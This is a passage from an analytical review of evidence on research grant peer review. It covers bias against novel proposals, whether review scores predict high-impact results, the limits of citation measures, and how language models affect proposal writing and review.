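Reviewers may be reluctant to back a novel proposal because they doubt it will work. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite studies of a pharmaceutical company and a NASA robotics challenge in which evaluators put a lot of weight on feasibility. The ERC told its panels not to shy away from risk, but one panel member advised applicants in an interview, "do not forget the feasibility aspects." However, according to the 2012 version of the medical school study, doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the novelty penalty there.

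Another explanation is that criticism carries more weight than praise. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this in two grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. After evaluators scored a project, the researchers showed them higher or lower scores from others and let them revise their own. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt's summary, evaluators lowered their scores after seeing lower ones by more than they raised them after seeing higher ones.

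If reviewers lower their scores more readily than they raise them after seeing other reviewers' scores, any proposal that divides them could suffer. Suppose three reviewers each give a conventional proposal a 6 out of 10, and give a novel one a 3, a 6 and a 9. Both proposals average 6. Each reviewer then sees the other two scores and moves halfway towards their average if it is lower than their own score, but only a quarter of the way if it is higher. The conventional proposal's scores stay the same. For the novel one, the 9 drops to 6.75 and the 3 rises only to 4.1, so the average falls to 5.6. If real panels behave this way, it could help explain why panel discussion moves more applications below a likely funding line than above it.

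The mechanism harms novel proposals only if reviewers disagree more about them, and the evidence on that is mixed. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader argue in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that novel ideas are less likely to win consistently high ratings, and so tend to lose when funders rely on a simple average. The Swiss grades also suggest that reviewers disagree more about novel proposals. But at the medical school, reviewers' scores varied no more for highly novel proposals than for the rest.

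Boudreau and colleagues attribute the penalty for novelty to the limits of expertise. An expert judges a new idea by comparing it with what has worked before, and the comparison becomes less useful the further the idea departs from earlier work. The researchers reached this explanation mostly by ruling out others, such as self-interest. It fits the finding that only the most novel proposals were marked down, and it would explain why neither hiding applicants' names nor averaging fourteen reviewers' scores removed the penalty. But the results would look much the same if reviewers had correctly judged that the most novel ideas were the least likely to succeed.

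Like peer reviewers, funding agency staff can be cautious. Veugelers and colleagues describe an NSF programme that let staff fund high-risk projects without sending them out for review, but staff routinely used only a small part of the money available.

Applicants may also hold back before any reviewer sees their ideas. In a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private funder, 78% said they would change their research substantially if grant agencies' demands did not constrain them. Early-career applicants rejected at the ERC's second step went on to publish less highly novel work, and Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest they had learned that novelty is not rewarded. In Switzerland, however, scientists whose work was novel were about 15% more likely than others to apply to Sinergia, so the prospect of a lower grade had not deterred them.

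### Is the penalty a mistake?

A lower score for a novel proposal can be an accurate forecast. Suppose a conventional project has an 80% chance of producing a paper with 100 citations and otherwise produces nothing, for an average of 80 citations. A novel project has a 10% chance of 600 citations and otherwise gets 10, for an average of 69. A reviewer who predicts average citations should score the novel project lower, but a funder looking for breakthroughs should prefer it because only the novel project can reach 600. A funder with hundreds of grants can also tolerate many failures, while a scientist with one grant may lose their laboratory if that project fails.

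It is unclear whether novel projects have lower average returns. Boudreau and colleagues cite Lee Fleming's research on patents, which found that new combinations of technologies were less successful on average but more variable, and more likely to produce breakthroughs. Veugelers and colleagues cite research finding that highly novel scientific papers had more citations on average and a wider spread. Neither finding shows what a reviewer should expect of a novel proposal, since projects that fail completely may never lead to a paper or a patent.

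A wider range of possible results does not have to produce a wider range of scores, so Boudreau and colleagues are wrong to suggest that scores for novel proposals should have varied more if reviewers were responding to real risk. Ten reviewers could all agree that a project has a one-in-ten chance of a great success, and all give it the same middling score.

Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the penalty for risk is larger than society should want, partly because of where it falls. It seemed larger for new investigators and in more novel areas, and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. They argue that funders should be more tolerant of risk when reviewers know least about a project's potential, because funders have the most to learn from trying those projects. However, the penalty grew clearly with novelty for only two of the four measures, pivoting and standing out, and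 the estimates for academy members are imprecise.

Reviewers may be reasoning soundly when they react more strongly to a newcomer's failures than to an established scientist's, because each new piece of evidence should matter more when they know little about the person. If an academy member publishes one paper that nobody cites, reviewers still have decades of her other work to judge her by. For a newcomer, the same paper may be a quarter of the record. Even so, the stronger reaction may discourage newcomers from taking risks.

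Azoulay and Greenblatt's second argument uses a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed for detecting discrimination. If a bank requires more of one group of borrowers than another, the borrowers it accepts from that group should repay more reliably. They found something similar among renewed grants: patents cited papers from the riskier grants more often. This held for all four measures of risk, although for extreme outcomes the result reversed once they controlled for the grant's earlier productivity. They conclude that risky grants have to meet a higher standard.

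But NIH could produce the same results while holding safe and risky grants to the same bar. Suppose the worth of safe grants is spread evenly between 40 and 60, and that of risky grants between 10 and 70. NIH judges each grant perfectly and renews everything above 50. It will renew half of the safe grants, with an average worth of 55, and a third of the risky ones, with an average worth of 60. Risky grants then have a lower renewal rate and better results among those renewed, as in the real data, even though both groups faced the same bar. Becker's test works only for grants close to the bar, and Azoulay and Greenblatt did not have the scores that would identify them.

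A more direct test would compare the outcomes of novel and conventional proposals that received the same score. If reviewers underrate novelty, the novel projects should turn out better. Neither study could run this test, because Boudreau and colleagues had no data on outcomes and Azoulay and Greenblatt lacked the scores. NIH has the scores, outcomes and proposal text for its funded grants, so its own staff could run the comparison.

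## Can scores pick out breakthroughs, and are citations a fair test?

A small share of grants produces most of the impact, so how much impact a funder loses by penalizing novelty depends largely on a few projects. If citations follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for very uneven quantities, the gap between the median and the mean in Li and Agha's data implies that the most-cited tenth of grants received about half of all citations.

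In a hypothetical example, a funder can afford five of ten proposals. One would draw 1,100 citations if funded, and the other nine would draw 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 180, making 2,000 across all ten. Panel A ranks the nine ordinary proposals in perfect order but puts the exceptional one sixth. It orders 40 of the 45 possible pairs correctly, and its five grants draw 700 citations. Panel B ranks the ordinary proposals exactly backwards but puts the exceptional one first. It orders only 9 pairs correctly, yet its five grants draw 1,300 citations. A lottery would average 1,000, so a funder seeking breakthroughs would do worse with Panel A than with chance, even though Panel A ranks the ordinary proposals perfectly.

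Rare successes are also hard to study. At the average rate in Li and Agha's data, Berg's 789 grants would yield about 40 papers in the top 0.1% by citations. If scores predicted such papers as well as Li and Agha estimate, the better-scored half of the grants would produce about 24 and the other half about 16. Berg's study could not reliably detect a gap that small.

### Two large studies of hits

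Li and Agha found that scores predict hit publications better than they predict ordinary citations. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015), the NHLBI study of 6,873 grants by Lauer and colleagues, seems to contradict this, because its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The study counts an article as a success if it drew more citations than 90% of articles of the same type, topic and year. Grants with better scores did produce modestly more of these top-10% articles.

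Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of measure. Li and Agha found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22.1% fewer top-0.1% papers. If scores follow a bell curve, the grants behind those papers would have scores only about 2.5 percentile points better than the rest, on average, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57. Their result for the top 5% corresponds to about 0.55. At either level, scores would not help a funder much in predicting whether a single grant will produce such a paper.

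The threshold in the NHLBI study was also easy to meet. Its grants yielded 62,468 articles, of which 13,507 (22%) were in the top 10%. That is about two per grant, so having one was not unusual. The study's AUC, like Fang and colleagues', gives no extra credit for exceptional grants, so it cannot show whether the panels recognised the few projects that changed cardiology.

The samples differ too. Lauer and colleagues studied only new projects in one area of medicine, and Li and Agha also found a weaker link for new projects than for renewals. Differences in statistical controls probably matter less, since Li and Agha's controls made their citation estimate smaller.

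The two studies also treated grant size differently. Lauer and colleagues found that better-scored grants had larger budgets, and that scores had no relation to the number of top-10% articles per million dollars. Li and Agha controlled for the size of the award and still found a link between scores and citations. Both results are possible. Suppose a $1 million grant typically yields two top articles and a $2 million grant yields three. If panels gave better scores to the larger projects, their scores would seem to predict more top articles in total but fewer per million dollars. Among grants of equal size, the same panels might still pick out the better ones. Results per dollar matter to a funder deciding how to spread its budget, but comparing grants of equal size is a fairer test of the reviewers' judgment.

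Neither study provides much evidence about breakthroughs among rejected proposals. Li and Agha think it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects high-potential applications, because better scores went with more influential research among the grants it funded. But this assumes that the pattern continues beyond the payline. If one proposal in a thousand is brilliant but so strange that it scores at the 60th percentile, it will almost never enter the data, and the results for funded grants won't show that it was missed.

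### Highly cited papers that journals turned down

Journals judge finished papers rather than grant proposals, but rejected papers are easier to follow than rejected proposals because most of them appear in another journal. In December 2014, Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero published a study of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. They compared the later citations of accepted and rejected manuscripts, according to a passage that Bloom (2014) quotes in *Peer review and gatekeeping*.

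*Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, in Physics Today, describes journals that accepted 62 manuscripts and rejected 946, of which 757 were later published elsewhere. On average, the accepted papers drew more citations than the rejected ones, and papers rejected after review drew more than those that editors rejected at once, so the process sorted ordinary manuscripts reasonably well. However, the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, including 12 that editors turned down without sending them to reviewers.

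The absence of accepted papers from the 14 most cited is poor evidence that the journals were averse to exceptional work, because accepted papers made up only 7.6% of the 819 that reached print. If acceptance had no connection with reaching the top 14, we would expect about one accepted paper among them, and there would be none about a third of the time. The result does count against the journals having a strong ability to recognise exceptional work. If accepted papers had been three times as likely as the others to reach the top 14, the chance that none did would be only about one in twenty. Publication in a famous journal should also have attracted readers, which makes the absence of accepted papers a little more surprising.

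Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* objects that scientists cite papers for many reasons, and that the study has no data showing that the rejected papers were groundbreaking. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it applies equally to the finding that journals chose well on average.

Other studies of journals are more favorable to reviewers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compared previously rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journals that eventually published them. Averaged across the rejecting journals, the rejected manuscripts received 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in their new journal. Economists often post drafts before publication, so Card and DellaVigna could follow papers whether or not journals accepted them. Clancy reports in *What does peer review know?* that papers with better recommendations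 from reviewers were more likely to be among the most-cited 2%. Even among rejected papers, those with better recommendations received more citations, so publication in a leading journal can't be the whole explanation.

### What citations leave out

All of this assumes that citations measure scientific value, but the number a paper can attract depends first on how many people work on its subject. If one laboratory in ten adopts a new technique and cites it once, it will collect 30 citations in a field of 300 laboratories and 900 in a field of 9,000. Lauer and colleagues removed the advantage of larger fields by comparing papers only with others on the same topic. But this method also removes any credit for choosing a topic that is about to grow, and that growth may be one of the most valuable things a reviewer can foresee.

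Lindner and Nakamura object to citations even within a field. They argue that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work, and cite only a small fraction of the relevant papers. Studies with strong positive results attract far more citations than equally relevant studies that found little or nothing. A careful trial showing that a popular drug doesn't work could save much money and suffering, yet draw few citations. High citation counts also don't guarantee that a finding is true. Lindner and Nakamura point to studies with more than 1,000 citations that other researchers could not reproduce. They warn that NIH would encourage the habits that produce unreliable findings if it judged grants by citations.

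Fame also distorts citation counts, since scientists may cite a well-known colleague when a stranger's paper would serve equally well. Li and Agha partly address this problem by controlling for the applicant's record and institution.

When these faults are random, they weaken the correlation with scores and make panels look like worse judges than they are. But they can also strengthen the correlation, because reviewers and citing authors belong to the same community. Suppose most researchers in a field wrongly believe that a disease in mice closely resembles its human form. Reviewers will give good scores to proposals that use the mice, and their colleagues will later cite the results. The scores will predict citations well, even if none of the research helps a patient. Controlling for the applicants' records would not expose the error, because it is about the mice rather than the applicants.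 The correlation shows only that reviewers can partly anticipate what their colleagues will find useful or interesting.

That problem is most serious for work that a field is slow to accept. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tracked citations to research articles published in 2001 across all scientific disciplines. As in their ERC study, they measured novelty by new pairs of cited journals, giving more weight to pairs whose journals had little in common.

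The weight depends on how often other papers cite each journal alongside third journals. In an example that Wang and colleagues give, papers cite journal 1 together with journals 3, 4 and 5 on 3, 0 and 5 occasions, and journal 2 with the same three journals on 6, 2 and 3 occasions. The cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the two patterns match, is

(3 × 6 + 0 × 2 + 5 × 3) / (√34 × √49) = 0.81

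The new pair therefore adds 1 − 0.81, or 0.19, to the paper's novelty score. A pair of journals with no such neighbours in common would add 1.

Highly novel papers had more variable citation counts than comparable papers and were eventually more likely to be among the most-cited 1%. According to VoxEU's *Bias against novelty in science*, a summary by the same researchers, highly novel papers were less likely to be top-cited when the researchers counted less than three years of citations. Their advantage became significant from the fourth year and kept growing. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain an advantage. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of average citations per paper, according to LSE's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016).

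The extra citations to novel papers came from other fields. In their home field, these papers were no more likely than others to be highly cited. A panel drawn from the home field could therefore correctly predict how colleagues there would receive a project and still miss most of the project's influence.

Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if at least one paper used it again within three years. Leaving out the combinations that nobody followed up may make novelty look more rewarding than it is, although the researchers also tested other versions of the measure. They caution that novelty and breakthroughs differ, since many breakthroughs grow out of a series of small steps.

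Slow recognition is a bigger problem for some grant studies than for others. Berg counted citations less than five years after the grants were awarded, and the research itself took up part of that time. Danthi and colleagues had about as long for the stimulus grants. Li and Agha counted citations up to 2013, so papers from their oldest grants had more than two decades to be cited, but papers from the newest had five years at most. Stopping the count early makes a panel that turned down novel projects look like a better judge than it was.

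### Outcomes other than citations

One way around shared taste is to use outcomes that people outside the academic field decide. Of the outcomes used in the large studies, patents come closest to this. Better scores were associated with more patents in Li and Agha's data, and private firms hold most of the patents that cite NIH-funded papers. A company has little reason to build on a finding only because academics admire it. But patents are still a partial test, because inventors may find famous papers more easily than obscure ones, and much valuable biology never leads to a patent.

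For medical research, a more relevant outcome is whether doctors use the findings. NIH's Office of Portfolio Analysis built a machine-learning system that predicts whether a clinical trial or guideline will cite a paper, using as little as two years of data after publication. ACT-IAC's *Machine learning system to predict translational progress in biomedical research* reports an accuracy of 84%, but even a weak system can have high accuracy if most papers never receive a clinical citation. The system's F1 score, which accounts for both missed papers and false alarms, was only 0.56 out of a possible 1. NIH could compare review scores with actual clinical citations of papers from older grants, and use the predictions only when it cannot wait for citations to accumulate.

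Researchers can also use questionnaires to measure impact. *A systematic evaluation of payback of publicly funded health and health services research in Hong Kong* used them to record the publications from 178 projects and how others had used the research. Projects with the largest awards produced about three times as many publications each as those with the smallest (8.5 against 2.8), but their papers did not receive significantly more citations per year. The study grouped projects by award size, not review score, so it is more useful as a model for measuring results than as evidence about reviewers.

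Another way to measure impact is to have experts rate research after it is finished. IDA, a US research institute, evaluated the NIH Director's Pioneer Award, which supports unusually innovative scientists. Because citation measures have known limitations, IDA also recruited 94 experts to judge the impact and innovativeness of 108 sets of researchers' "top five" papers. Experts can recognise an important negative result or a clever method that few people have used. But these experts come from the same community as the original reviewers, and they may already know which papers became famous.

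The choice of outcome matters even more in education research, where a successful project may change how people teach without attracting many citations. In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied 8,715 NSF education awards from 1990 to 2020. They measured each proposal's novelty by how much its title and abstract differed in meaning from earlier projects in the same NSF division, whereas some other studies infer novelty from the applicant's papers. They then compared scholars' output after a first award with that of scholars who had not yet won one but later did.

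Scholars published more after an award in all four divisions, but their average citations per paper fell, clearly so in three. The results for novelty conflict. In the main statistical model, novelty mostly made no detectable difference, but in the division that funds research on learning it was associated with 65 fewer citations per paper (confidence interval 2 to 128 fewer). That estimate is hard to believe. Gao and colleagues describe their novelty measure as standardised, so 65 should be the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty, yet it is almost five times the average fall in citations after an award in that division. When they instead compared the most novel 30% of projects with the least novel 30%, the most novel did better on publications, citations and journal standing in three of the four divisions.

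Gao and colleagues suggest that only very novel projects may follow a different pattern, but they do not establish why the two analyses disagree. They also left out scholars with more than one NSF grant, which probably removed some of the most successful. Their data cover only funded projects and include no review scores, so they cannot show whether reviewers undervalued the novel ones. Their outcomes also do not include changes in teaching practice or student learning, which were the purpose of many of the awards.

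## How much of what predicts success is on the page?

Most reviewers see the applicant's CV when they judge a proposal. Li and Agha found that NIH scores predict citations even among applicants with similar records, so NIH reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals themselves. It is less clear how much of this required the full text, and one funder has tested this by withholding the full text from some reviewers.

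*Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) describes an experiment that the Dutch Research Council ran inside a real competition for early-career awards of €800,000. For 182 applications in the social sciences and humanities, the council recruited 41 extra panellists alongside the 58 regular ones. About half of the extra panellists received each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the others received the CV and a one-paragraph summary. If the full text contains something panellists recognise as important, the extra panellists who read it should agree more often with the regular panellists, who had all read it.

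Extra panellists who had the full text of the applications agreed with regular panellists only slightly more often than those who didn't. Given two applications, they preferred the same one as a regular panellist 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% for those without the full text and 50% for guessing. The 3.7-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.43), but the experiment was small. The margin of error on the difference is roughly nine points either way, so the full text could account for all of the agreement above chance or none of it.

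Panellists scored the research plan and the researcher separately. Even when both panellists had read the full proposals, they agreed on which plan was better only 53.4% of the time, and on which researcher was better 59.7% of the time. The full text therefore seems to add little that panellists agree on. Reading it may still have changed their rankings in different directions, which a measure of agreement can't detect. The one-paragraph summary may also have given panellists most of what they needed for this first cut.

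### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

Agreement among panellists does not show which projects will work. To find that out, someone has to carry out both ideas that reviewers liked and ideas they did not. This is expensive in biology, but a small project in AI research can be finished in weeks. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran such an experiment in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas from natural language processing, which deals with text.

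In an earlier study, the team collected ideas from experts and from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Other experts scored the written ideas without knowing their source. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Of these ideas, 19 came from experts and 24 from the model. Each researcher chose a topic, and the team then assigned them an idea at random. They had three months and could change details of the experiments, but not the proposed method. On average they spent 103 hours on the work (113 for expert ideas and 94 for the model's) and then wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

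Nobody used the first scores to decide which ideas to carry out, so the experiment avoids the selection problem in studies of NIH grants. The table shows average scores before and after the work, on a scale from 1 to 10 (best).

| Criterion | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | Change | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
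| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four criteria. The model's ideas scored clearly higher on paper but lower on every criterion after the projects were carried out, although with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

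Expert ideas kept their average scores on three of the four criteria, but reviewers were not accurate about individual ideas. The next table shows the correlation between ideas' scores before the work and their scores afterwards.

| Criterion | Expert ideas | Model's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 0.16 | −0.09 |

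With so few ideas, none of these correlations differs clearly from zero. Combining the two groups gives a correlation of about 0.02 for the overall score, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.3. The results are therefore consistent both with no correlation and with the correlation of about 0.2 that is plausible for NIH scores and citations, but a strong correlation looks unlikely. Differences in the participants' skill will also have weakened the correlation because, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out, the outcome depends on the person carrying out the idea as well as on the idea itself.

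The reviewers' comments explain much of the fall. Reviewers who read only the idea often assumed the method would work. One thought an idea for reducing bias would make a paper "worthy of acceptance at any conference" if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They also noticed missing comparisons with other methods and high computing requirements, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

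Some of the model's plans were also impractical. One had a dataset that does not exist, and six included human evaluations that participants replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. For one of the six, the planned ratings by native speakers had been a major reason for its high excitement score. But leaving out all six did not shrink the gap between the model's ideas and the experts'.

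The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, and newer models may produce ideas that work better in practice. The finding about reviewers should last longer, because human experts gave all the scores. They preferred the model's ideas on paper, which suggests that the qualities they rewarded were not the ones that make a project succeed. The finding may not apply to every kind of research, because all the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, and only six of the 43 were about safety.

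### What experts miss in a written idea

Reviewers may predict poorly because proposals lack the information they need, or because they fail to use the information that is there. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for the second explanation in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They showed experts descriptions of two competing ideas from AI papers, without the results, and asked which had performed better on a set of standard tests. Across 45 pairs on five topics, a majority vote of five experts picked the better idea 48.9% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

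The team also trained the language model GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. This system was right for 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and for 77% of a full set of 1,585 pairs. Models without the training did no better than guessing, even when they could search the same papers. So the descriptions and the older literature must contain clues to what works, and experts seem to miss many of them.

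The comparison with experts is less reliable than the system's 77%. It covered 45 pairs, of which the system got 29 right and the experts 22, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each judgment. The descriptions also came from finished papers. Researchers often settle the details of a method after seeing which version works, so the descriptions may contain clues that a real proposal would not.

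A fairer test used 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas from the experiment by Si and colleagues. The system was right for 21 of them (63.6%), but guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The system also predicts only which method will do better on chosen tests, so its predictions don't show whether those tests measure anything important.

### What authors know about their own papers

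Applicants also know things about their work that they never write down. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such knowledge in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, a study of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Just after the submission deadline, before anyone had seen a review, the organisers asked authors with several submissions to rank them by quality, and 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. The researchers matched 1,527 of these papers to citation records and counted their citations over the 16 months from July 2023.

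The table compares each author's best and worst submissions, first as the author ranked them and then as the reviewers scored them.

| Papers | Sorted by | Average citations, best | Average citations, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted | Reviewers' final scores | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected | Author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected | Reviewers' final scores | 10.0 | 9.2 |

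Only the differences for authors' rankings were statistically significant. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had at least one author who ranked them first, and 14 had the best initial review score among an author's submissions.

The authors' advantage over reviewers among accepted papers depends heavily on one paper, which drew 979 citations. Its authors had ranked it first among their submissions, while reviewers scored it below the others. Without it, and assuming it counted only once in each average, the citation gap between the best- and worst-rated papers shrinks to about 10 for authors' rankings and grows to about 11 for reviewers' scores, so the reviewers would do about as well as the authors.

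The rejected papers provide better evidence for the authors' rankings, since that paper was not among them. But the comparison puts reviewers at a disadvantage there too, because their scores largely determine which papers the conference accepts. Range restriction therefore affects those scores much more than it affects authors' rankings.

Authors' rankings of their own papers contain information that review scores lack. When an author's papers had similar review scores, the one the author preferred still tended to get more citations. Authors had worked on these papers for months and knew which results were solid and which ideas could lead to further work. Part of their advantage may be research taste that they could not have explained to a reviewer.

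Authors' rankings may also partly reflect how others had already received their papers. The papers they ranked lowest were more likely to have been rejected by another conference. Authors had also posted more than a quarter of the submissions online before the deadline, so some already knew how colleagues had reacted.

Authors might also have made their predictions come true by promoting their favourites. Su and colleagues found that the favourites were still cited more after excluding citations by the papers' own authors, and that authors had posted both groups of papers online at about the same time. The favourites also had more citations in the first two months after the conference opened, probably too early for publicity there to have led to new papers citing them. These checks do not rule out that authors put more work into improving their favourites after the survey.

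These authors all ranked finished papers, whose results they had already seen. A grant applicant has to guess how the research will turn out, and may have much less of an advantage over reviewers. The rankings also compare only papers by the same author, so a funder cannot use them to decide which of two applicants has the better project. ICML has since announced that it would use authors' rankings in decisions for its 2026 conference, which might tempt some authors to rank their papers less candidly than in 2023.

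### Language models as writers of proposals

Text becomes a less reliable guide to the applicant when a language model has written part of it. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how common this is in US grant applications. They analysed about 4,100 confidential proposals to NIH and 1,600 to NSF, including rejected ones, which two large universities provided. They also analysed 131,000 public summaries of grants that the two agencies had funded.

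To detect the use of language models, the researchers had a model rewrite summaries of grants that began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Some words were more common in the rewritten versions than in the originals, so the researchers could use the mix of words in a later summary to estimate what share of its sentences a model had altered. Estimated use rose sharply from 2023. Grants then fell into two groups, one with almost no altered sentences and another centred on roughly 10% to 15%.

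The main analysis compares proposals by the same investigator, so differences in ability between scientists cannot explain the results. At NIH, proposals with high use (the 75th percentile) were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use (the 25th percentile), a sizeable difference when NIH funds only 13% of R01 applications. At NSF, Qian and colleagues found no significant link.

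Proposals with more model use were also less distinctive. The researchers used software that represents a text's meaning as a point in space, and measured how far each summary was from those the same agency had funded the year before. Among funded grants, those with high use scored about 4 percentile points lower in distinctiveness than those with low use at NIH, and about 5 points lower at NSF.

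When a model rewrote the 2021 summaries without changing their scientific content, their average distinctiveness hardly changed, so the projects themselves, and not just their wording, have probably moved closer to what the agencies already fund. Language models may encourage this shift, since their research ideas cluster more narrowly than those in human papers, according to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026). But investigators may also use a model more often when their project is already conventional.

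That second possibility makes the NIH result hard to interpret. Panels may have rewarded the better writing or the safer projects that happened to come with it. NIH grants with high model use produced about 5% more publications in their first year or two, but not significantly more highly cited ones. At NSF, model use had no detectable link with publications. The agencies still differed when Qian and colleagues compared only biomedical and clinical grants and added those from the US Department of Defense, so the mix of fields does not fully explain the differences. The researchers suggest that NIH reviewers may favour incremental projects that are easy to carry out, but they did not test this.

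### Language models as reviewers

A language model can score a proposal without seeing the applicant's record, so its scores can help show how much of a reviewer's judgment comes from the text. Thelwall and colleagues gave the vision and approach sections of 2,267 UK proposals to six models small enough for the funders to run on their own secure computers. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times with differently worded instructions, and the researchers averaged the results.

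The model's average scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, lower than the 0.24 between one human reviewer and another. The 0.26 is higher because an average of several reviewers is easier to match than a single score. The model's scores should have a correlation of about 0.4 with the average score that all qualified reviewers would give, compared with about 0.49 for one reviewer's scores.

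The model therefore came fairly close to a single human reviewer, even without the sections on the team, budget and ethics, which might have helped it do better. It matched panel members less well. Its correlation with individual members was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members. Given two proposals, it would pick the one reviewers preferred in 57% to 61% of cases.

Models may need very little text to predict expert scores. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* tested Gemma 3 27B on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with expert scores when it read only the title and summary, and 0.24 when it read the full text. With so few proposals, the drop may be due to chance, but, like the Dutch experiment, the study found no sign that the full text adds much.

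Neither study followed the projects to see how they turned out, so these correlations show how well a model imitates reviewers, not how well it predicts success. A model could agree with reviewers partly because both respond to confident, fluent writing. Some funders are using such systems anyway. The Spanish foundation la Caixa has a model pick out weak proposals, which people then check quickly before the foundation rejects them. In the UK, a funder's use of "AI triage" to reject proposals has dismayed researchers, according to a *Science* headline on the project page for University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*

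### What happens when polish is cheap

Before language models, a clear and well-organised proposal took many hours to write, and applicants who understood the problem could write one more easily. Good writing therefore gave reviewers some evidence about the applicant, apart from the plan itself. Economists call this a costly signal, and it works only while strong applicants can produce it more easily than weak ones.

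Suppose 40 of 100 applicants have strong projects. Without language models, 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones submit a polished proposal. That makes 32 polished proposals from strong applicants and 12 from weak ones, so a polished proposal has a 73% chance of describing a strong project. Now suppose that with language models, 95% of the strong applicants and 90% of the weak ones submit a polished proposal. The projects are the same, but 38 polished proposals now come from strong applicants and 54 from weak ones. The chance that a polished proposal describes a strong project falls to 41%, so polish is almost useless for identifying strong projects, which make up 40% of the total anyway.

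Galdin and Silbert (2025) study this problem for job applications in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data from a website where employers may receive about 60 applications within minutes. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but made them less informative overall. The better letters did not win more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

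Something similar has happened with scientific papers, where complex writing used to be a sign of quality. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints, or papers posted online before a journal accepts them. They found that language models had reversed this relation, so that more complex writing now tends to indicate a weaker paper.

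A written justification also contains claims that reviewers can check, whether a person or a language model wrote it. If an applicant says that developers will run a new test for deception before release, reviewers can ask the developers. The justification is weaker evidence of the applicant's skill when a language model can write it, but it can still be useful as a description of the project.

But reviewers will have less time to check each proposal if easier writing leads people to submit more. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-assisted proposals as already outpacing the capacity for manual review. Reviewers who cannot check the claims may rely more on the applicant's reputation, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Thelwall and colleagues warn that if funders use language models to screen the extra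 proposals, applicants may start writing for the models instead of for experts.

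## If scores cannot separate good proposals, how should funders choose among them?

A funder that can afford only 13 of every 100 proposals has to choose among them, even if it has little trust in its panel's scores. Instead of following the ranking, it could hold a lottery, fund proposals that one reviewer strongly supports, or let its staff decide. The best method depends on what kind of information the scores contain.

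| Rule | What the funder pays for | When the rule works well |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | The proposals with the best average scores, until the money runs out | Even small differences in average score reflect differences in merit |
| Partial lottery | The winners of a draw among proposals that reviewers have judged good enough | Reviewers can tell good proposals from poor ones, but not one good proposal from another |
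| Golden ticket | The panel's choices, plus a proposal that one reviewer insists on | A lone supporter knows something that the average hides |
| Programme officer's choice | Whatever an expert on the funder's staff selects after reading the reviews | The officer has extra knowledge, or uses the reviews better than an average does |

Until recently, many NIH institutes came close to strict ranking. The weakness of strict ranking is that a different choice of reviewers can reverse a decision. In a 2006 study that Wang describes, Mayo and colleagues found that even the proposal ranked first would have lost its funding in 9% to 35% of cases because of which two reviewers read it.

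### Drawing lots among good proposals

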